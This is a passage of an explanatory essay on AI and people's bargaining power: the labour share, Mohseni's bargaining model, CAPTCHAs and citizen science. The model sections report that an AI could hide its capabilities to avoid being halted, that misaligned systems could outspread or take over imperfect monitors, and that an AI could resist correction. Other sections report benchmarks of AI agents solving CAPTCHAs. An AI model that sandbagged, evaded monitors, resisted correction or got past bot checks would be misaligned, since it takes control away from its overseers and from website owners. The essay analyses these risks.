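If an hour of work yields $100 of output and workers receive 60% of it, they earn $60. If automation raises the output to $130 and cuts their share to 50%, they earn $65.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that something like this has already happened. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019. In eleven other rich countries, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they calculate held wage growth back by about 6%. They conclude that in all twelve countries, automation that lowered the labour share further would raise average wages.

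These estimates assume that markets are competitive and that technology causes the fall in the labour share. If companies are instead using market power to keep more of the income, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall along with the labour share. In their theory, for a given amount of capital per worker, wages are also highest at one particular labour share and fall if the share drops below it. Evidence that countries were still above that point before 2022 does not show what happens as the share approaches zero.

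Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, also finds that better AI raises wages, unless AI can replace labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates describe past technology, and AGI would by definition be a far closer substitute for people.

The latest US labour share, for the third quarter of 2026, is 52.7%, a record low just below the previous quarter's figure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Hourly pay still rose by 0.7% over the year after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. By a separate Commerce Department measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers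 received less than half.

The figures do not measure how much of the decline comes from technology. Autor and Kausik list other possible causes, including globalisation, weaker unions and changes in market structure. Workers can also lose leverage while their wages rise. In the invented economy, the wage rises two and a half times as compute grows from 200 to 27,000 units, but the share of output lost if half the people stop working falls from 34% to 5%.

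## Bargaining power: what each side has if no deal is reached

Suppose a firm makes 100 a day with a worker and 40 without her, and she could earn 20 elsewhere. At any wage between 20 and 60, both are better off than if they part. As in the repair example, competition among firms would raise the wage within that range, and competition among workers would lower it. With only one firm and one worker, they have to bargain over the wage.

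The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no deal, here 40 for the firm and 20 for the worker. In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) considered two rational, equally skilled bargainers who know each other's preferences. He assumed that they would not settle for a deal if another was better for both, that removing options they would not have chosen does not change the outcome, and that they gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. From these assumptions, he proved that they choose the deal with the largest product of their gains over the disagreement point.

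At a wage of 40, the firm keeps 60, so each side gains 20 and the product is 400. At a wage of 50, the worker gains 30 and the firm gains 10, so the product is only 300. When both sides measure their gains in money, the rule amounts to an equal split of the surplus:

wage = worker's fallback + ½ × (output together − firm's fallback − worker's fallback)

The surplus in the example is 100 − 40 − 20 = 40, and the worker gets her 20 plus half of that.

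### Better and worse fallbacks

Now a machine comes on the market that would let the firm make 75 without the worker. The surplus shrinks to 5 and her wage falls to 22.5. The firm still hires her, because it keeps 77.5 with her and would make only 75 with the machine. She produces as much as before but earns little more than half as much, even though the firm never buys the machine.

| Situation | Firm's fallback | Worker's fallback | Surplus | Wage |
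|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Machine available | 75 | 20 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Machine available, and other jobs pay less | 75 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| No machine, but a second identical worker | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, the firm needs only one worker, and the two bid against each other until one accepts 20. If the firm can't reach a deal with one worker, its fallback is to hire the other, which leaves it with 80. In all four rows, the firm makes more by hiring someone than by hiring nobody, so the worker it hires is useful.

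Technology can also raise the wage. If a new tool lets the firm make 200 with the worker and 80 without her, the surplus is 100 and she earns 70. But if the tool lets the firm make 200 with her and 140 without her, the surplus and her wage both stay at 40, even though output has doubled. Brynjolfsson's claim that people keep bargaining power when AI complements their work therefore holds only if AI adds more to what the two sides can do together than to what the firm can do alone.

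Some evidence suggests that the threat of automation lowers wages even where firms have not adopted the technology. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found this effect when he compared US wages with an index of how easily machines could do each job. The effect was larger in labour markets with stronger unions. One explanation, based on the formula, is that an improvement in the firm's fallback can reduce the pay of workers whose union has won them 40, but not of workers who already earn only their fallback of 20.

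By contrast, evidence from Germany suggests that unions can help workers resist employers' power, even if they also give their members more to lose. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, estimates that the average German manufacturer pays workers 79 cents of each extra euro they bring in. In East Germany, exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs where unions were weak. This is compatible with Arnoud's result because Arnoud measured wages, while Byambasuren measured the gap between wages and what workers contribute.

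AI may also be weakening workers' fallback options. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared US occupations in knowledge-intensive industries before and after the release of ChatGPT. It ranked occupations by the share of tasks that language models can do or speed up. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of this ranking was associated with a 4.9% fall in median hourly wages by 2025, with no detectable change in employment. Starting wages had fallen by 10.8% by mid-2026.

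The rate at which workers in the more exposed occupations moved straight to another job also fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Their decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay, so an employer could pay less without losing as many workers. Azar and colleagues cannot tell whether firms wanted less of this work, became choosier about whom they hired, or employed people who found it hard to switch occupations. Any of these would worsen the worker's fallback. The study measures exposure to AI rather than its use. Because it compares occupations with one another, it does not show what happened to wages overall.

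A few employers can make a large difference to workers' fallback. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence*, small firms that employ people survive alongside AI firms and keep wages up. Once AI is good enough at coordination for AI firms to grow very large, they undercut the small firms, and no firms that employ people remain. Wages then fall to what people could get without these jobs, a bigger loss than the small firms' share of output would suggest.

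### People and AI as the two sides

Mohseni applies bargaining theory to people and AI, treating them as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources such as land, energy and materials. The model's only assumption about AI systems is that they act as if they pursue goals, which can differ from people's, so it applies whether or not they have inner lives.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
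| Human share | x | The fraction of resources that people get; the AI gets the rest |
| Capability | κ | What the AI achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources |
| Independence | θ | The fraction of its output the AI could still produce without human cooperation |
| Cost of conflict for people | δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if there is no deal |
| Cost of conflict for the AI | γ | The output the AI loses if there is no deal, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
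| Alignment | α | The weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else counts) |
| Bargaining power | p | The AI's weight in dividing the gains from a deal |

Mohseni uses "bargaining power" narrowly, to mean advantages other than a better fallback, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. In the wage example, an equal split of the surplus of 40 gives the worker 20, for a wage of 40. With the same fallbacks, if the firm were patient enough to hold out for three quarters of the surplus, the worker would get only 10 of it, and her wage would be 30.

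The model compares people's welfare under a deal with their welfare before AI existed, which is a different standard from the disagreement point. Before AI, people had all the resources but used them less productively. Human welfare in the model is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands, with s = 1 before AI. Because welfare depends only on s times x, people are as well off as before if they hold a share of 1/s. If AI doubles productivity, for example, they need half the resources.

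### When an exchange can leave people better off

An AI with zero alignment gives people resources only in return for their cooperation. If people get a share x, the AI keeps 1 − x and produces κ × (1 − x). Without their cooperation it could use all the resources, but it would produce only κ × θ. Leaving aside any damage people could do, the AI gains from a deal only if

κ × (1 − x) > κ × θ, which simplifies to x < 1 − θ.

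An AI that becomes a thousand times as capable gets a thousand times as much from working with people and a thousand times as much from working without them. The largest share of its output that it would give up for their help therefore stays the same, equal to the fraction that depends on them.

People need more than 1/s to be better off than before, and the AI will give less than 1 − θ, so a deal that benefits both sides exists only if

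θ < 1 − 1/s.

If AI makes human resources twice as productive, such an exchange can work only while the AI's independence is below 0.5. If it makes them ten times as productive, the limit is 0.9. At full independence, no such exchange can work, however productive AI makes those resources.

These limits also assume that people can keep working on a share of 1/s, but human labour, institutions and infrastructure need some minimum share to function. If that minimum were 20%, the AI would have to provide at least that much to get any cooperation, so the limit in the tenfold case would be 0.8.

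Comparative advantage guarantees much less than the model requires. It implies that people add something, so independence is below 1. At an independence of 0.95, people's cooperation is worth 5% of the AI's output, which is less than they need in either case.

Below the limit, a good deal is possible but not certain. Suppose AI triples the productivity of human resources, so people need only a third of them to be as well off as before, and the AI depends on people completely. Suppose also that people would lose half their old welfare if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power in the narrow sense would offer people just enough to make them prefer a deal, about 13% of the resources. They would accept and end up about half as well off as they were before AI.

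Mohseni also traces an illustrative path on which capability, independence, the AI's bargaining power and what people would lose in a conflict all rise together. Productivity is again three times its old level, so the limit on independence is about 0.67. Without alignment, people fall below their pre-AI position when independence reaches only about 0.34, because by then the AI can take most of the gains from the deal. Over 16,384 combinations of parameter values, a deal that benefits both sides was available in 62% of cases, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

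### When people can do damage

A party that contributes nothing may still be able to harm the other side. The AI then accepts a human share of up to 1 − θ + γ, where γ is the fraction of its output it would lose in a conflict. If people could destroy 20% of the output of a fully independent AI (θ = 1), it would accept a human share of up to 20%. If productivity has risen tenfold, people need only a tenth of the resources, so the threat could protect them.

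γ is a fraction of what the AI can produce, so it depends on the AI's capability. If the AI's output grows a hundredfold and the damage people can do stays the same, γ falls from 20% to 0.2%, which is far too little. Such an arrangement also would not benefit both sides, because the AI would do better without people.

### When only alignment is left

If the AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear from people, every resource it leaves them is a loss to its own goal. It will leave them enough only if it gives enough weight to their welfare. When the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, the weight it needs is

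α = κ / (κ + s/e), where e is about 2.72.

With a tenfold rise in human productivity, the required alignment is 0.21 at a capability (κ) of 1, 0.96 at 100 and 0.9996 at 10,000. The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goal, but for any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches perfect alignment as κ grows.

That trend depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. An AI that wanted a fixed number of things, and had them, would not need near-perfect alignment to leave people enough.

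Alignment may also be hard to maintain if AI systems compete. In the model, systems that keep more resources spread faster, and an aligned system keeps less because it leaves some for people. If aligned systems leave people 10%, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of the resources of each one caught, the average penalty is 15% and misaligned systems die out. If monitors catch only 30% of them, the average penalty is 9% and they spread. If the monitors are themselves AI systems, there is also a tipping point. In the first example, misaligned systems take over once they exceed a third of the population, because too few honest monitors remain.

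### What the model assumes

Mohseni assumes that humans lose leverage in four ways as AI becomes more capable: the AI becomes more independent, its bargaining power rises, it loses less from conflict, and people lose more from conflict. Mohseni also assumes insatiable goals and the faster spread of systems that keep more resources.

Rising independence is the most important of these for the protective argument. It would come from AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. In Korinek and Suh's case where hard tasks never run out, independence would stay below 1, but people would still need it to stay below the limit. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for the labour, chips and power it needs, as well as how capable it is.

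The model also simplifies dependence by assuming that the AI loses all the benefit of human cooperation if the human share falls below the minimum, and none of it otherwise. In practice, people might withdraw some kinds of work and not others, and the AI or its owners might replace them one task at a time.

### Chokepoints

People compete with each other, but the analysis so far has treated humanity as a single party, like the only worker available to the firm. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy the input it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its fallback, the payoff it would have without a deal, even if the AI could produce nothing without the input. Any group that asked for more would lose the business to another that asked for slightly less. If the groups differ only in their fallbacks, the group that gets the deal can receive no more than the second-lowest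 fallback. With fallbacks of 10, 15 and 30, the group whose fallback is 10 gets at most 15.

To do better, suppliers need a chokepoint, an input that the other side needs and can get from only one supplier or one united group. The two workers in the wage example could create one by agreeing to bargain together. The firm would again have a fallback of 40, so one worker would work for 40 while the other earned 20 elsewhere. If they split the total equally, each would have 30 instead of 20. But either could do better by secretly offering to work for 35 and keeping all of it, so the agreement holds only if they can trust each other or punish whoever breaks it.

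Workers' knowledge raises the same problem. *Labor as Capital*, a working paper on employers' use of workplace data to train AI, reports a survey experiment. Workers who learned that surveillance data might train AI models became less willing to document their work and more likely to say they would evade monitoring. They strongly supported letting each worker own the data about their work. In the paper's formal model, individual ownership can backfire because each worker who sells data weakens the others' bargaining position without taking that into account.

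A chokepoint protects whoever controls it, which may not be most people. Some proposals for governing AI rely on chokepoints such as chips and data centres. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% controls what the AI needs. Even with no alignment, the elite stays better off than before AI until independence exceeds 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off when independence is only 0.5. This gap comes from assuming that the rest bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. One reason to expect ordinary people to have a weaker bargaining position is that they compete with each other.

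### Promises that the stronger side may not keep

Suppose the machine in the wage example cannot work until the worker has taught it her job. Once it works, the firm can make 75 without her and 110 with her. She and the firm could share an extra 10, for example by raising her wage from 40 to 45 and the firm's income from 60 to 65. But after the machine has learned the job, an equal split of the new surplus would give her only 27.5. If she expects the firm to renegotiate, she will refuse to teach the machine, and both will miss out on the gain.

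This is a commitment problem. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to demand better ones. The weakening party may therefore prefer to act while it still can. A contract would solve the worker's problem if she could rely on a court to enforce it, but an AI might later outwit whoever enforces an agreement with it. Mohseni concludes that people should set up any such commitments while they can still halt the development of more independent AI.

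In his model, people halt AI development if the deal they expect once AI is stronger is worse than what they have now. Halting can be wasteful, because some other division of the future gains might have left both sides better off. In a worked example, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the possible later situations when alignment is zero and in 86% when it is 0.8. The share is higher at 0.8 because a moderately aligned AI treats people so well at first that they have more to lose by going on. Wasteful halts disappear only when alignment exceeds about 0.995.

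People also have to know how capable the AI is, and the threat of halting it makes this harder to find out. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI would do better by hiding its abilities. Mohseni shows that this holds for both aligned and misaligned systems, provided that hiding has a small enough downside for them and highly capable systems are not too common. Tests would then not reveal capability, and catching a system hiding its abilities would not show that it was misaligned. He therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

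*Beyond Control*, an essay on legal rights for AI, points out that an AI would also have reason to doubt people's promises not to attack it. A small shift in the balance of power could break a peace that rested on such promises. The essay describes a proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain from continued trade. Mohseni replies that these gains disappear as the AI stops needing people.

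### Objections to the model

A very rich AI economy might be able to support people while giving up very little of its wealth. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), a Twitter thread by Eliezer Yudkowsky republished by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the scale with a billionaire's fortune. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, but Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Even if he valued a biscuit at more than $77, nobody could sell him one at that price, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

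The comparison shows that an AI does not have a reason to provide for people just because doing so would take few of its resources. But Mohseni accepts that growth makes it easier for an AI that cares a little about people to give them enough. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the alignment required at full independence stays at about 0.73 in his formula instead of approaching 1. How far productivity can rise is uncertain, because people will always need some land, food and energy. They may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI that is easy to satisfy in other ways could still resist correction.

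Several AIs might compete for people's help. Two firms that each make 100 with a worker and 40 without her would bid her wage up to 60. If a machine let both firms make 75 without her, they would bid only up to 25. Competition among AIs would raise the human share only to 1 − θ, which is zero at full independence. Copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, might bargain together instead of competing.

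Very unequal partners sometimes stay together for a long time in nature. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from free-living bacteria and still benefit their hosts. Mohseni answers that the hosts still need them and have taken control of most of their genes. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do one of their essential jobs. Domestic animals depend on a stronger partner, humans, who decide how they live and whether they breed.

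An independent AI might leave people alone if no deal were reached. If it could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have, they would keep their pre-AI position. Mohseni agrees, but points out that people could lose a great deal without any violence if an AI outbid them for land and energy.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that most AIs with goals of their own would have little reason to harm people. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it had the right to own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips legally instead of risking being shut down for theft or fraud. A commenter replies that a peaceful bargain can amount to extortion, and that the terms would get worse for people as it became easier for AI to fight them. Barnett's case is therefore strongest before AI far exceeds human ability,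 while people can still do it serious harm.

Finally, AI may remain a tool with no goals of its own. Everyone else then bargains with whoever owns or controls it. Independence becomes the fraction of the controllers' output that they could produce without other people's work, and alignment becomes how much they care about everyone else. A perfectly obedient AI would not restore the bargaining power of people who do not control it, and could reduce that power by replacing their work.

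## CAPTCHAs: tasks chosen because machines failed at them

A CAPTCHA is a short test that a website uses to tell people from computer programs, for example before someone opens an account or buys a ticket. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The test should be easy for people to solve and hard for any computer, but a computer must be able to set and mark it.

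A website usually knows the answer to its CAPTCHA already and only wants evidence that a person gave it. Once programs can solve the puzzle, it loses its purpose. In most other human-only niches, the organiser wants the work done and would accept it from a machine that did it well. CAPTCHAs are therefore the purest kind of human-only niche, and a good test of whether people gain leverage from being the only ones who can do a task.

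### From distorted letters to digitised books

Two groups independently invented tests with distorted letters in 1997. In a 2003 paper, von Ahn and three colleagues argued that such tests would be useful whether or not programs could pass them, because either the test would keep programs out or somebody would have solved a hard problem in AI.

By 2008 people were typing more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, according to an estimate by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*. At about 13.5 seconds each, that comes to some 375,000 hours a day. Their reCAPTCHA system, launched the year before, used this time to digitise old books and newspapers:

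1. Two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or it was not in the dictionary, the system set it aside.
2. A website visitor saw this word next to another one whose answer the system knew. Anyone who typed the known word correctly passed as human.
3. The visitor's answer for the unknown word counted as one vote, and each program's reading counted as half a vote. The system accepted a reading once it had at least 2.5 votes.

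reCAPTCHA correctly transcribed 99.1% of 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, compared with 83.5% for standard text-recognition software. The professional transcripts used as the answer key originally contained 189 errors, almost as many as reCAPTCHA's 216. In the first year, people solved 1.2 billion of these puzzles and deciphered 440 million words. By then, more than 40,000 websites had signed up, and matching the system's output would have taken over 1,500 full-time typists. Von Ahn and colleagues suggested labelling images in a similar way, and Google did so after buying reCAPTCHA in 2009.

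### When machines caught up

By 2008, programs could read some ordinary text CAPTCHAs more than 90% of the time, but the same programs failed on every reCAPTCHA. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) found in *Re: CAPTCHAs* that a program written specially for reCAPTCHA solved 18% of puzzles from late 2009, while people solved 75–90%.

Google matched human accuracy on distorted text in December 2013. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) reports that a neural network its engineers built to read house numbers in street photographs also read the hardest reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy. People's success rate in 2008 was 96.1%. Reading distorted text had therefore been a human-only task for about 16 years, and reading reCAPTCHA's version of it for six and a half.

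When the result became widely known in April 2014, Google said it no longer relied on the typed answer alone to decide who was human, according to Engadget's *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (2014). That December it introduced a version that let most users skip the puzzle, as InfoQ's *Google Uses Machine Learning to Simplify CAPTCHA* (2014) reported. Other users had to pick out the pictures in a grid that showed a particular object, such as a traffic light. Researchers were publishing attacks on image CAPTCHAs by 2016, and by 2020 a program had matched people on Google's grids, about six years after the grids appeared.

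In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. They compared the results with the best published figures for programs:

| Type of CAPTCHA | People, correct | Programs, correct | People, seconds | Programs, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 99.8% | 9–15 | under 1 |
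| Google's checkbox | 71–85% | 100% | 3–5 | 1.4 |
| Google's image grid | 81% | 85% | 15–26 | 17.5 |
| Image grid from hCaptcha, a rival service | 71–81% | 98% | 18–32 | 15 |

The comparison is not quite fair to people. The figures for programs come from earlier studies with other puzzles, and the text figure is Google's result from 2013. People's score for text measures how often participants agreed with each other, and it rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored. On Google's image grid, people and programs were close in both accuracy and speed.

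Websites kept using these puzzles after machines could solve them. Of the 200 popular sites that Searles and colleagues inspected, 68 used reCAPTCHA and 14 still used distorted text. A puzzle that programs can solve may still slow spammers down or cost them money. It also takes up everyone else's time, and *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 reCAPTCHA users, concluded that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA.

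### New puzzles reopen the gap

Designers responded by looking for tasks that the newest AI could not do. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested AI agents, which operate a web browser by themselves, on 20 types of puzzle, such as sliding a piece into place or adding up dice. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25%. The agents often had the right plan but clicked a few dozen pixels away from the target, according to *CAPTCHAs aren't just annoying, they're a reality check for AI agents* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university where the project began.

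Within a year, newer models were solving up to 90% of some complex logic puzzles, and several of the same researchers designed 27 new types of puzzle. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that people solved 98.8% of these, in 31 seconds on average. GPT-5.2 solved 5.9% at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3%. Each model attempted only 135 puzzles, so GPT-5.2 solved about eight.

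In 2008, von Ahn and colleagues considered a CAPTCHA broken if a program could solve even 5% of its puzzles, because programs could retry at almost no cost. GPT-5.2's 5.9% success rate on the new puzzles exceeds that threshold, but it cost $6.02 per attempt, or about $102 per correct answer, which few spammers could afford. The new puzzles therefore rely on AI being expensive as well as bad at solving them, and AI work of a given quality has been getting cheaper quickly.

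*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used new puzzles of the same 20 types as *Open CaptchaWorld*. People solved 94.1% of them, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. A much smaller model scored 11.4% before training on such puzzles and 70.5% afterwards, when it equalled or beat people on four of the 20 types. Further training raised its score to 71.7%. The gap between people and the best AI on these types shrank from about 53 points in May 2025 to 22 in September 2026, though the two studies gave the models different ways of controlling the browser. Developers have released stronger models since.

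### Tests of how a puzzle is solved

Some newer tests check how a user solves a puzzle as well as the answer. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 90%, and four models read distorted text perfectly. On harder versions of five types, Opus's score fell to 62%.

For eight of the CAPTCHA types, Song and colleagues also checked whether the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with a genuine attempt. With this check, Opus's score fell from 88% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 45%. The main results do not include people, so it is unclear how many human users such checks would also reject.

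Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* reports a similar difference between answers and behaviour. Claude, GPT and Gemini models did about as well as people on a classic CAPTCHA but solved it in measurably different ways. The difference disappeared when the researchers trained a model with full knowledge of what the test measured, but it returned when the model faced other tasks. Roundtable sells a system for verifying that users are human, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that machines remain detectable.

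Even if such tests keep working, they measure something few employers want. A company that needs a page transcribed wants accurate text and has no reason to pay extra for human mouse movements. People could therefore remain better than any machine at behaving like people and still lose every job in which only the result matters.

Researchers are still proposing new tests. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) proposes a CAPTCHA based on motion, while *aCAPTCHA* (2026) reverses the usual test and checks whether a user is a capable AI agent. For almost thirty years, designers have kept finding tasks that people do easily and machines do badly. This seems at first to support the view that there will always be new tasks for people.

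But a lasting human advantage protects bargaining power only if somebody wants the tasks done. Designers choose CAPTCHA tasks because machines do them badly, and the answers, such as the total shown on a picture of dice, are usually of no use to anyone. reCAPTCHA was unusual because its answers were useful, but within seven years of its launch, Google's network could read its hardest text.

### What paid solvers earned

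Spammers need to get past large numbers of CAPTCHAs, and by 2006 some were paying people to solve them. Motoyama and colleagues studied this market by buying answers from eight services and signing up as workers with two. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Workers had earned as much as $10 per thousand in 2007, but typical offers fell to $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and 75 cents in 2010. Some people worked for 50 cents per thousand that year. At 75 cents per thousand, someone who solved one CAPTCHA every 12 seconds would earn about 22 cents an hour.

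In 2010 no general program could solve CAPTCHAs as well as people, so machines were not holding these wages down as they were in the repair example. Software had lost most of the market to human solvers, and the operator of one solving service who had tried it called it "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles would have to make over 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than people at 50 cents per thousand solved. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before that.

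Pay was low because solvers competed with one another. A CAPTCHA has to be easy for nearly everyone, or it would keep out the website's own visitors, so nearly anyone with an internet connection could replace a solver. The services recruited in China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam, and on freelance job sites the people looking for this work greatly outnumbered the recruiters. Spammers needed people because machines could not do the work, but they did not need any particular solver, and interchangeable workers who compete get little more than their next best alternative.

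At one service, the hundred highest earners averaged $106 a month in December 2009. A month later, after the service cut its bonuses, the average was $47. Motoyama and colleagues compared these earnings to the wages of low-paid textile workers in Asia.

Harder puzzles did not help the workers either. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a CAPTCHA that asked people to tell cats from dogs. Five weeks later a solving service called DeCaptcher began solving it for $4 per thousand, double its normal price. The new puzzles took 39 seconds instead of 17, but DeCaptcher's workers apparently got the same rate per puzzle as before. If so, their hourly pay for this work fell by more than half, and the service kept the whole price increase.

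One service, ImageToText, charged much more than the others, at $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Its workers coped far better with unfamiliar puzzles and languages. They solved a home-made version of the cat puzzle about 40% of the time, while most rivals solved it less than 7% of the time. Customers would evidently pay for speed and adaptability, which are scarcer than the ability to read distorted letters. How much of the $20 reached the workers is unknown.

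A union of all solvers could have raised wages, but only as far as customers' profits allowed. Customers won't pay more for work than they gain from it, even if no machine can do it. Gmail accounts, which required a CAPTCHA, typically sold for about $8 per thousand on the underground market. Even if solvers had received all of that, they would have earned $2.40 an hour at 300 puzzles an hour.

Academic buyers paid much more. Searles and colleagues first offered Mechanical Turk workers 30 cents for ten CAPTCHAs and a short questionnaire. After the work was done, they realised that this was less than the US minimum wage and doubled it, to the equivalent of $60 per thousand CAPTCHAs or about $8 an hour. Because the workers had already accepted the lower amount, the increase did not result from their bargaining power.

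The cost of a machine can be a very poor guide to what people earn for the same kind of work. In 2026, GPT-5.2 cost $102 per correct answer, about 100,000 times the tenth of a cent that the cheapest services charged for a human attempt in 2010. The puzzles and the years differ, but no plausible adjustment for that would close the gap.

### Visitors, customers and website owners

Most people who solve CAPTCHAs earn nothing. At 2010 wages, the 1.2 billion answers reCAPTCHA collected in its first year would have cost between $600,000 and $1.2 million. The visitors who supplied them got access to a web page and, in some cases, the satisfaction of helping to preserve old books. A visitor who objected could leave, but the system would show the word to somebody else.

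Visitors do have some leverage as customers, because a shop that annoys them may lose a sale. In a second experiment by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started a set of CAPTCHAs gave up before the end, even though they were paid. People who met the puzzles while filling in forms to create accounts were more than twice as likely to give up as those who had agreed only to solve CAPTCHAs. Users had complained for years about unreadable letters before Google spared most of them the puzzle in 2014. Their complaints mattered because websites wanted their business, and websites would have wanted it even if machines had always been able to read the letters.

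A working CAPTCHA also gives the website's owner power over AI agents. *Open CaptchaWorld* grew out of work on a shopping agent that kept getting stuck at the login or checkout page. The owner decides whether to keep the puzzle, and an owner who wants the agents' business can remove it without asking the people who can solve it.

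## Citizen science: volunteers and the software trained on their work

Citizen science is research in which members of the public volunteer to do part of the work. Projects that have volunteers sort images on a website are also a form of human computation. Unlike most CAPTCHA answers, the results are useful in themselves. Volunteers do not depend on the work for a living, so they can stop whenever they like.

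The table follows four such tasks from the year a project first organised volunteers around them.

| Task and project | Opening | Parity | Displacement | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting galaxies (Galaxy Zoo) | 2007 | Between 2014 and 2022 | 2022 | Labelling examples for a model, spotting oddities |
| Predicting protein structures (Foldit) | 2008 | About 2021 | About 2021 | Designing proteins, repairing flawed structures |
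| Tracing neurons (EyeWire, FlyWire) | 2012 | Not yet | Partial: software makes the first draft | Correcting the draft |
| Identifying wildlife (Snapshot Serengeti) | 2012 | 2017, for most images | Not established | Counting animals, rare species |

### Galaxies

A galaxy's shape reveals how its stars move. By 2007 a telescope survey had photographed nearly a million galaxies, far more than astronomers could sort by eye. Most studies therefore used substitutes for shape that software could measure, such as colour, and this distorted their results. One team that used such criteria to select elliptical galaxies found signs of new stars forming in 5% of them, while another team that picked out ellipticals by eye found such signs in 18%.

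Galaxy Zoo asked the public to classify galaxies. Anyone who correctly identified more than 11 of 15 sample galaxies could take part. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) report that about 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications of 893,212 objects, an average of about 38 per object. The results were consistent with those of professional astronomers. A follow-up asked about finer details and collected another 16 million classifications, according to Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013) in *Galaxy Zoo 2*.

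These answers also became training data for software. In 2014 a neural network won a public contest to predict what Galaxy Zoo volunteers would say about an image. Until 2022, 15 years after the project began, its catalogues gave scientists the volunteers' own answers. Since then, scientists have relied mainly on the predictions of models trained on those answers. The current models, called Zoobot, were trained on about 100 million volunteer answers.

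Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, describe how this works for Euclid, a European space telescope. Zoobot could already recognise the features of galaxies, so the team only had to train a final layer that connects those features to Euclid's images, using labels from 9,976 volunteers on 114,000 galaxies. The team asked for five people's answers on most galaxies, compared with typically 40 in earlier rounds. The volunteers made roughly 640,000 viewings in total, about a sixtieth of the number in the first Galaxy Zoo. Zoobot then produced a catalogue of 378,000 galaxies within weeks, while earlier catalogues had taken three and a half to five years.

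When at least 80% of volunteers agreed on an answer, Zoobot gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on each of the 13 questions, and more than 99% of the time on seven of them. It was less reliable on details such as the number of spiral arms. These scores measure agreement with volunteers, so they cannot show whether Zoobot is better than the volunteers, and it may have learned their mistakes.

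Walmsley and colleagues argue that this way of working makes volunteers "even more vital". Each answer now improves a model that will eventually classify about 100 million galaxies, whereas people have looked at fewer than two million in all Galaxy Zoo projects over 15 years. Each answer therefore has more effect than before, but the project needs far fewer new ones and keeps the 100 million answers it already has. The volunteers' leverage depends on how much worse the catalogue would be without their new answers, which is much less than the value of everything Zoobot has learned from people.

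### Proteins

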